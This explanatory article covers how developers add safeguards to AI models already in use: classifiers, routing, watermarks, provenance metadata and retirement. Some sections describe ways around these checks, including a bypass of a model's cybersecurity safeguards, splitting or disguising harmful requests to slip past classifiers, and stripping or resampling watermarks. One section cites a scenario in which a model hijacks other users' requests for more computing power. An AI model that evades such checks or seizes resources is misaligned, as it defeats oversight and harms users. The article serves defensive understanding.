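# Adding safety features to AI models already in use: how it is done, and why developers often retire older models instead

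## What can be changed after a model is released

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The developer sets the weights through training, which takes months, and then releases the model to the public. People may use it for a year or more. During that time, researchers sometimes find a danger that the developer missed, or a government introduces a new rule.

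A retrofit is a safeguard that the developer adds after a model is released. One example is a watermark, a hidden signal in generated text or images that a detector can find. Another is a classifier that flags harmful requests or answers. The classifier can be a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal state. Developers often put the safeguard on the next model instead and withdraw the old one.

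How much a developer can change after release depends mainly on who runs the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host most of their models themselves or through cloud partners, and people use them through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer of a hosted model controls both its weights and the software around them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

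### The path of a request

The developer of a hosted chatbot can ban a user, cap the number of prompts per hour or limit a feature to approved customers, all without retraining the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of such measures, including blocklists, allowlists and caps on prompts, users and applications. Blocking some users doesn't affect the others, provided that the developer can tell them apart. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for everybody because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

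Next the service adds a system prompt to the request, which gives the model instructions before it receives the user's message. The developer writes these instructions for its own app and can change them in minutes. Users may notice a new refusal or a change of tone, but they seldom see the text that caused it. API customers usually write their own system prompts, so the developer has less control over them. System prompts are also weak safeguards, since a model can fail to follow its instructions and a determined user can often get it to ignore them. Cruder settings are more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues list a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), forced session resets and limits on outside tools. Users do notice these changes, because the product does less than before.

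An input classifier screens each request before it reaches the main model. Anthropic retrofitted one to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is Anthropic's own and covers only the one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks attacks that nobody had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

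Users noticed this retrofit even on harmless requests, because the classifier also blocked some ordinary coding and debugging work. BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, reran its tests after Fable 5 returned and reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and refactoring from 73.6 to 38.4. It blamed the new guardrails for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* carried the figures with a warning that they lacked independent verification, so they deserve caution. A decline is plausible, though, because Anthropic itself had warned of more false alarms.

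If the request passes, the model computes its answer from the weights. This is the only step that a developer cannot change without further training or direct editing of the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, and researchers have also tried to erase particular concepts from a model. Both methods have drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training can also change answers unrelated to the danger, and a customer may discover this only when another task goes wrong.

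A model's weights produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a step called sampling picks one. The developer can change the rule for picking without changing the probabilities. Many text watermarks do this, tilting the choice in a pattern that a detector can look for but a reader wouldn't notice. Other changes to sampling are easy to notice. Anthropic has withdrawn three settings that let customers adjust sampling: temperature, top_p and top_k. *Model deprecations* records that software still sending them under the API version of 21 October 2026 gets an error. Anthropic does not present this as a safety measure, but it shows that a developer can alter sampling across its models without issuing new weights.

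An output classifier checks the model's answers. O'Brien and colleagues list viral genome sequences and code that resembles malware as outputs to filter. They argue that the filter should act automatically, because blocking a pathogen design achieves nothing once a user has received it. The user sees a refusal or an answer that breaks off halfway. If the classifier needs the whole answer, the service can't show it word by word, so the user may also have to wait.

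When the service delivers a file, it can still attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made. This metadata stays with an image or video only until someone removes it. The service can also keep a log, which helps the developer find misuse after it has happened. Few users would notice either measure.

### Snapshots and aliases

Companies that build products on a model test it first and do not want it to change afterward. Developers therefore offer snapshots, versions whose weights they promise not to change. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists snapshots from May, August and November 2024 and says that with a snapshot "performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that any revised version gets a new ID.

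An alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. Google Cloud offers aliases that automatically move to the latest stable Gemini model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and advised customers to name a specific version in finished products, according to its *Models overview*. Some models have had no fixed version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists only the name chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT was using at the time.

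Users cannot tell from a model ID alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The ID claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a snapshot dated 29 September 2025, while claude-sonnet-4-6, in the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation, and it calls the belief that these undated IDs move between snapshots a common misconception.

If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of request, it has to release the result as a new snapshot. Customers on an alias get the protection when the developer points the alias to the new snapshot, but customers on the old snapshot get it only when they choose to migrate, and they often have the most software to retest. To protect them without breaking its promise to leave the old snapshot unchanged, the developer has to work on the systems around the weights. Most retrofits to hosted models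 are therefore classifiers, routing rules, account limits and changes to sampling.

Anthropic's guarantee covers a model's weights. The company says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's promise of consistent behaviour appears broader and is harder to reconcile with adding a strict new classifier. If a service sends a customer's debugging task to another model, it may matter little to the customer that the original model's weights are unchanged.

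A downloaded copy of an open-weight model comes with none of these controls. Whoever runs the copy writes the system prompt, picks the sampling rule and decides whether to use classifiers. The developer can publish a safer version and urge people to switch, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can add safeguards only for its own customers. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because the restrictions they describe are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

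### Four responses to a newly found risk

A developer that learns of a new danger in a hosted model can retrofit a safeguard, return users to an earlier version, replace the model with a successor that has the safeguard built in, or retire the model. These options differ in whom they protect and how soon. A safeguard retrofitted to the layers around the model can reach every user within days, whereas a replacement protects only those who have switched to it, until the developer retires the old model and the rest have to switch.

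*Deployment corrections*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2023, set out most of these options. It started from the premise that testing before release will miss some dangers, and sorted the possible responses into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. The first four are retrofits in the sense used here, though a tighter rate limit is a borderline case. Shutdown ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it along with the associated data and systems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the list and presented the measures as a spectrum of options that a developer can combine.

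In one of the worked examples from 2023, a developer finds evidence that somebody is using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model running for an approved list of safety-critical customers and rolls everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Rollback helps only if the earlier model lacks the fault. In another scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The developer shuts it down and doesn't bring back any earlier models until it has checked those models for the same behaviour.

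The 2023 table does not list replacement by a newer model. O'Brien and colleagues were writing about emergencies, when a developer cannot count on having a safer successor ready. Outside emergencies, though, developers ordinarily replace a model with a newer one and then retire it. OpenAI tells customers that it regularly retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and it recommends a successor for nearly every model it is withdrawing.

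Shutdown does the most damage to customers, whose applications may stop working. Microsoft withdrew its early chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, but hardly anything depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both cases, worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

In practice, a single case can combine these categories. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days and came back with a retrofit. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing unit, evaluated both the original and new safeguards before the model returned. The classifier now diverts some requests to Opus 4.8, which amounts to a rollback for each of those requests.

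### What it means for a model to decay

A model's safety can decay after release even though its weights stay the same. For the same input, the model produces the same probabilities as on release day, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but its protections become less suited to its surroundings. This differs from what engineers often call "drift", in which a model's predictions get worse because the world no longer resembles the training data.

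One cause is that known attacks accumulate. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards, it will keep working against frozen weights until the developer blocks it from outside. New attacks can appear soon after release. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a newly reported bypass, not because the model had changed. Lacsina writes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the fix changed the layer around the model but did not fundamentally change the model itself. People also find new uses for old weights. O'Brien and colleagues note that outside tools, agent frameworks (software that lets a model carry out a string of actions by itself) and automated prompt engineering can make a released model more capable, and so more dangerous, than it was when its developer tested it.

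Safety standards also rise, so a model that met every expectation at its release can fall short of a later law or industry norm even if its weights haven't changed. Developers build newer safeguards for other models, usually the current flagship. Some of these, such as a classifier that reads only text, carry over easily to older models, but a detector that reads a model's internal state doesn't because it has to be retrained for each set of weights.

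The danger an old model poses depends on what it can do as well as on how well its developer still guards it, so a model whose safeguards have weakened is not necessarily more dangerous than its successor. When Anthropic does not trust Fable 5 with a request, it sends the request to an older model, reasoning that the older model can do less harm with it. That reasoning has limits, since Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as in the Amazon report.

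Anthropic's terms for the stages of a model's life do not make clear whether a legacy model can still get new safeguards. Anthropic classes models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A legacy model "will no longer receive updates", and Anthropic may deprecate it later. But under Anthropic's versioning rules, even an active model never receives new weights, so "updates" must mean something else, which Anthropic does not specify. The word might mean further snapshots in the same line. It might also cover the classifiers and other safeguards around the weights, in which case a legacy model would stop getting retrofits just as it began to need them more. The question is theoretical for now, because no model in Anthropic's current table is labelled legacy. OpenAI's *Deprecations* once defined "legacy" in almost the same words, but OpenAI has since dropped the term and now classes models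 as active, deprecated or shutdown.

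## Adding a watermark to an existing model

A developer can start watermarking the text of a model that has been public for years without retraining it, because the watermark is added during sampling. New sampling software uses a secret key to help choose each token, and anyone with the key can test a few hundred tokens for the resulting pattern. The simplest tests need only the text and the key, so they still work after the developer retires the model.

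### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this and tried it on OPT, a family of language models that Meta had already released. The software goes through four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a watermark.
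2. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, along with a secret key if the developer wants to keep the watermark private. The result looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. That result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The Greek letter γ stands for the green share, often one half.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of each green token, converts the logits into probabilities and samples from them.

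With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between a green token and a red token that were equally likely, it now picks the green one about 88% of the time. But if a red token had a 99.9% probability, the bonus lowers it only to about 99.3%. The watermark therefore affects the text mostly where several words would do. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that bans red tokens. The resulting watermark is very easy to detect, but the rule would often stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

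To test a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will hit green about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

Here n is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. The numerator is how far g exceeds the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 100, give or take about 7. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2.

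Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which a text of this length reaches with 129 green tokens. In theory, only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high, so a company that checked a million human-written texts should expect to flag about 30 of them.

In their main test, OPT-1.3B generated about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each with δ = 2. The average text had about 160 green tokens, for a z of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. When they halved δ to 1, it caught only 76.7%. A text with 130 green tokens is thus weakly marked and barely passes the detection threshold.

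### Short, edited and predictable text

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of a text, but chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of the length. A text that is 65% green, like the one with 130 green tokens out of 200, would score only 2.1 if it were 50 tokens long, and would need 178 tokens to reach 4. A typical chatbot reply of one or two sentences may be too short to reach that score.

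Changing one token can disrupt the watermark at two positions, because each token also determines the lists for the next one. Suppose someone changes 54 scattered tokens in an average text from the OPT test without knowing the lists. About 108 positions then have only a chance rate of green tokens, so the expected green count drops from 160 to just under 128 and the text falls below the threshold. Cropping does much less harm because the remaining passages keep their pattern, although the text is shorter.

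The watermark is weaker in predictable text because the sampling rule can change fewer of the tokens. If the wording forces 120 of 200 tokens, about 60 of those will be green by chance. Even if 80% of the other 80 are green, the total is 124 and z is 3.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show failures of this kind, including a hockey report full of dates and times, which scored 2.4, and a news passage the model had memorised, which scored −1.1, no better than human text. They also give the example of a code loop that adds up an array, which a person and a model would write almost identically.

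Repetition can cause the opposite error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 30 times collects 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that the detector count each repeated pair only once. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that engineers worry detectors will flag boilerplate code and configuration files written by people, and repetition may be the reason for their concern.

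### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities and so some of its wording. This is a drawback for an older model, because customers have often built products around the way it already writes. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), can leave the probabilities unchanged on average.

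The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. Then it runs a knockout tournament. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, illustrate it with the prompt "My favorite tropical fruit is", for which a model gives mango a probability of 50%, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%.

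With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from these probabilities. Mango will probably be drawn several times, and durian may not be drawn at all. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first score advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners then compete on their second scores, and the last two on their third. The winner becomes the next word.

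The scores favour different fruits in different contexts, so mango still wins half the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues prove this for matches between two candidates. Matches between three or more give a stronger watermark but distort the text.

Even the undistorted version makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied. The software leaves a token unmarked when the four tokens before it have already appeared in that order in the same response, because the same bias would otherwise recur and could push the model into repeating itself.

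The simplest detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 and watermarked text slightly more. In one of Omidi and colleagues' tests, the watermarked texts averaged 0.548 and the detection threshold was 0.515.

### The live Gemini trial

Google tested the watermark on live queries to its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Google went on to watermark Gemini's responses as standard.

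A smaller experiment had a similar result. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B-IT, one of Google's open-weight models, gave to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference for either on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

This is strong evidence that people chatting with Gemini didn't notice the change. It is weaker evidence about business customers of an older model. Only some users rate responses with a thumbs up or down, and software that processes a model's output never does. An average over millions of conversations could also hide a fault that affects one rare kind of task.

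### How many rounds to use

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice. After enough rounds, all the surviving candidates are copies of the same token, so the remaining rounds can't affect the choice and their scores are pure noise.

Omidi and colleagues proved that if the detector takes a plain average, the share of watermarked texts it catches first rises with the number of rounds, then falls, eventually to the false-positive rate. Their tests on 100-token texts from Gemma-7B matched the theory. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 4% of watermarked texts with one round, 88% with 28 rounds and 1% with 100. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends part of this finding, showing that the signal per layer must decline in every existing layered watermark that leaves the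 probabilities undistorted.

A Bayesian detector avoids the decline, though it requires more computation. It learns from examples how much evidence each round provides and gives little weight to rounds that provide none. Omidi and colleagues proved that its detection rate levels off and never falls.

They also built an attack that exploits the weakness of the plain average. The attacker sends the same prompt to the watermarked model many times, collects the winning tokens and runs an extra tournament among them using new random scores. On three models, five extra rounds cut the detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 5%. Five rounds need 32 calls to the model for every token, or 3,200 for a text of 100 tokens. Paraphrasing the text with another model would take much less computation, so a developer has more reason to worry about that.

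### What each older model still needs

Google's *SynthID* guide for developers describes the watermark as a software component that adjusts the model's logits. A developer turns it on by passing a configuration to the function that generates text. This needs no extra training, but a company that runs several older models has to repeat most of the other work of adding a watermark for each one.

First, the component has to fit the software that serves the model. Google offers a ready-made version for Transformers, a widely used open-source library, but a commercial service may run an older model on its own code. The watermark must be applied after any settings that narrow the choice of tokens. SynthID-Text also needs some randomness, so it cannot mark anything if a customer sets the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely token. A green-list watermark can still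 work at that setting because the bonus may change which token is most likely.

Many services also use speculative decoding (the SynthID paper calls it speculative sampling), in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This speeds up generation, but the watermark must remain detectable. Dathathri and colleagues offer one method that preserves the watermark's strength but may slow the service, and another that preserves the speed but may weaken the watermark. They tested the faster method with Gemma 7B-IT as the large model and Gemma 2B-IT as the draft model, and the large model accepted about as many proposed tokens as it did without the watermark. An older model with a different draft model would need its own test.

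Watermarking adds little computing time. On Gemma 7B-IT, watermarking with 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57%. The extra computation stays the same as models grow, so it would be an even smaller share of a larger model's total.

The developer then has to check quality on the tasks customers still use the model for. It should test code and structured output, such as JSON, separately, because a misplaced bracket can break a customer's program and rigid formats carry so little of the watermark's signal that it may be undetectable. Customers can't easily find this out themselves. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, someone asked whether structured output affects the watermark, and Google's reply did not address the question.

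Finally, the developer has to calibrate the detector. According to Google, models that share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) can share a watermark and a detector, but only if the detector's training examples include text from each model. The developer has to generate those examples while each model is still running. It also sets two thresholds that sort texts into watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain.

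Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to make more certain predictions of the next token, which weakens the watermark. An older model may therefore be easier to watermark than its successor, though training on human feedback can also make a model's predictions more certain.

The choice of detector depends on how people will use the result. Someone estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can tolerate more false positives than a university deciding whether a student cheated. Omidi and colleagues favour the Bayesian detector because it catches more watermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, tests SynthID-Text with a z-score instead, on the grounds that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. The z-score is also practical for an older model because the developer can work out its expected error rate without training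 a detector.

Using separate detectors also increases the total number of false positives. If a developer runs five detectors, one for each group of models, and each wrongly flags 1% of human text, then nearly 5% of human texts will be flagged by at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The developer can raise every threshold, but then each detector misses more watermarked text. This gives developers a reason to use a common watermark where the tokenizers allow it.

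### Images and audio

Marking images and audio depends less on the model that made them. Developers add provenance metadata to the finished file, so one piece of code can sign the output of every image model a company runs. The usual format is C2PA, an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record can include which tool made the file and when, and a cryptographic signature lets others confirm who issued the record.

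Software can also add a watermark to a finished image or recording by making changes too small to see or hear. SynthID has versions for both, which work very differently from SynthID-Text. Software can slightly adjust millions of pixel values in an image, but it can watermark text only through the choice of words.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) and the company's help pages describe how the two kinds of signal fail:

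| Signal | What a checker can learn | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | The tool, the date, the issuer and sometimes the editing history | Deliberate stripping, uploads and downloads, format changes, resizing, screenshots |
| SynthID in an image | That the image came from OpenAI's tools | Compression, cropping, added noise, heavy editing; it is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot |
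| SynthID in audio | That the audio came from OpenAI's tools | Very short clips, compression, added noise, substantial editing |

Using both a watermark and metadata makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. A screenshot discards the metadata but often keeps the watermark. When the metadata is intact, it gives a checker far more information than the watermark can. A determined person can remove either one. InfoQ reports that a free tool for stripping metadata and rewriting text to disrupt watermarks gained thousands of stars in less than a day on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

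OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, the year after releasing the model, and later did the same for its ImageGen and Sora models. On 19 May 2026 it announced SynthID watermarks for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. On 31 July 2026 it extended SynthID to audio, and in October it announced an extension to text in the EU.

It is less clear which image models the May change covered. OpenAI's announcement lists products, and a product can offer several models. In June OpenAI told users without qualification that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API include both signals. By August it was promising them only for "supported" images and warned that coverage can vary by product, model, export path, file type and creation date. It did not list the supported models. A customer who still uses an older image model through the API therefore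 can't tell from these pages whether its images carry the watermark.

According to both versions, images made before the signals were available may have none. The developer can update the service but cannot add signals to files that people have already saved.

If OpenAI's public verification tool detects a signal in an image or audio file, it reports that the file came from OpenAI's tools. If it detects nothing, the result is inconclusive, because the file might come from an unsupported model or might have lost its signals after it was created.

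### Partial coverage

When a developer watermarks its newer models but not its older ones, even a very good detector misses the older models' output. Suppose unmarked models produce 20% of a company's output and the detector catches 95% of the marked output. The detector then catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the company's total output.

Of the 24% that it misses, 20 percentage points come from the unmarked models and only 4 from the detector's own errors. A perfect detector would therefore raise the total only to 80%. If the company instead marked half of the remaining output and kept the same detector, the total would rise to 85.5%. At this stage, adding the watermark to one busy older model can raise the total more than years of work on the detector. Marking an old model that hardly anybody uses makes little difference, because the total depends on how much of the output is marked.

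That reasoning assumes that people choose models for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Someone who wants to pass off AI text as their own can deliberately pick an unmarked model, and watermark detection will then catch none of that text. A little-used old model can therefore matter out of proportion to its share of traffic, if it writes well enough for the job.

Partial coverage also makes a negative result harder to interpret. If the company marked everything, a long, unedited text without a watermark probably didn't come from the company. With a fifth of the output unmarked, it still could have.

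Google's first deployment of its SynthID-Text watermark had a gap of this kind, because it covered the Gemini app and the web but not the API. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that looks for watermarks by sending a model many prompts and analysing its answers. The test detected SynthID-Text when the researchers added the watermark to Gemma-7B. They found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, which matched Google's account of where it had deployed the watermark.

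Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start and that the company is working to add it to earlier models, as part of its response to the EU's marking rules.

Even if a company watermarks text from all its models, text from other companies' models is unaffected. Dathathri and colleagues point out that a watermark can't identify text from developers who don't use one, and that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open-weight models.

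## Adding classifiers around an existing model

A classifier can stop a harmful answer before it leaves the service, unlike a watermark, which helps people identify a model's output afterward. For an older model, a classifier that reads only text is cheaper to add than a detector that reads the model's internal state.

### How classifiers screen a conversation

An input classifier can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it misses requests that look innocent and lead to harmful replies, which an output classifier can catch. A streaming output classifier updates its score as each token arrives, and the service cuts the answer off when the score passes a limit. This avoids most of the wait for a complete answer.

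In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined an input classifier with a streaming output classifier at Anthropic. During their tests, an error in the surrounding software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A developer who adds a classifier to an older model therefore has to test both the classifier and its connection to the model.

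In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find methods that damaged the answers less.

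An exchange classifier replaced the input classifier. It reads the request first, then keeps checking the answer together with the request, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise.

The developer also decides what happens when a classifier flags something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists blocking or changing the answer, ending the session, requesting human review and, in severe cases, contacting law enforcement. The service can also send the message to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

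Classifiers can also examine saved conversations later. This suits an older model because it adds no delay and requires no change to the live service, but it cannot stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use powerful offline classifiers to find jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on.

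### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

The quickest option is to instruct an existing language model to judge whether each message is harmful, which requires no training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this is simple to set up but becomes expensive as traffic grows. A model trained for the task takes longer to build but usually costs less to run.

Sharma and colleagues began training their classifiers with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content included methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers in both categories. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model invent new attacks.

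Finally, they fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. All the training material was text, so the classifiers did not depend on the internals of the model they would guard. If a new danger appears, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

The streaming classifier had a harder task, because it had to predict after each token whether the full answer would be harmful, and harmful and harmless answers can begin with the same words. In one version, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on the highest score so far instead of the current score. This matched how the service would use the classifier, because a lower score later makes no difference once the service has stopped an answer.

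The threshold is the score at which the service acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues generally set their thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the system with separate input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of requests, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Classifiers set to the same flag rate on WildChat can therefore have different refusal rates on real traffic. An older model used mainly by biology companies could have a much higher rate than a general chatbot, so its developer should check the threshold on that model's own traffic.

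### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

If the developer cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the classifier still catches the same 95 harmful requests, it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8.7% of its flags are correct. The developer would need a better classifier to achieve this, because raising the threshold on the existing one would also make it miss more harmful requests.

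These numbers affect what a developer can reasonably do with a flag. Blocking one answer only slightly inconveniences a harmless user, who can rephrase the question. If every request came from a different person, banning everyone who triggers a flag would remove about 105 harmless users for each harmful one at the higher rate. Human review is fairer but slow. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours at the higher rate and 90 at the lower one.

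Repeated flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag, but repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once may keep working. This is why Anthropic's researchers focus on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a subject.

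### What Anthropic's first system achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use.

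Sharma and colleagues built the second version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and trained it to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests that included new kinds of attack, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The second version had a much lower refusal rate than the first on ordinary use, raising refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

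The best evidence of robustness therefore comes from human testers' attacks on the stricter prototype, while the figures for practical overhead come from the version fit for customers, which had only automated tests in this study. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, found one universal jailbreak in the first-generation system.

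### A cheaper system in 2026

The exchange classifier worked better but cost 50% more to run than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger, more accurate one. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because its flags did not lead directly to refusals.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a detector that uses the main model's internal activations (numbers the model already computes while processing text). The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combined their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

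Cunningham and colleagues tested each system by asking people to try to get around it and obtain answers to eight weapons questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production requests refused |
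|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an external classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing costs is plausible. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, a system costing 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%. This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates the final system would add if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

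The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from different classifiers and different traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without controlling the answers. The final system refused about a third fewer requests than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, and two of their intermediate systems refused fewer still.

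The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the older design's rate, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and bounty rules also changed between some of the tests.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty for the system with two external classifiers found none either, but experts working outside that bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not guarantee that a skilled and patient attacker will also fail.

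### What carries over to an older model

Developers can easily move a text classifier from one model to another. Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design, used with Claude Sonnet 3.7, to the exchange classifier, used with Claude Opus 4. They considered the comparison fair because Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier, not the model behind it. They later placed a classifier built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 around Opus 4.

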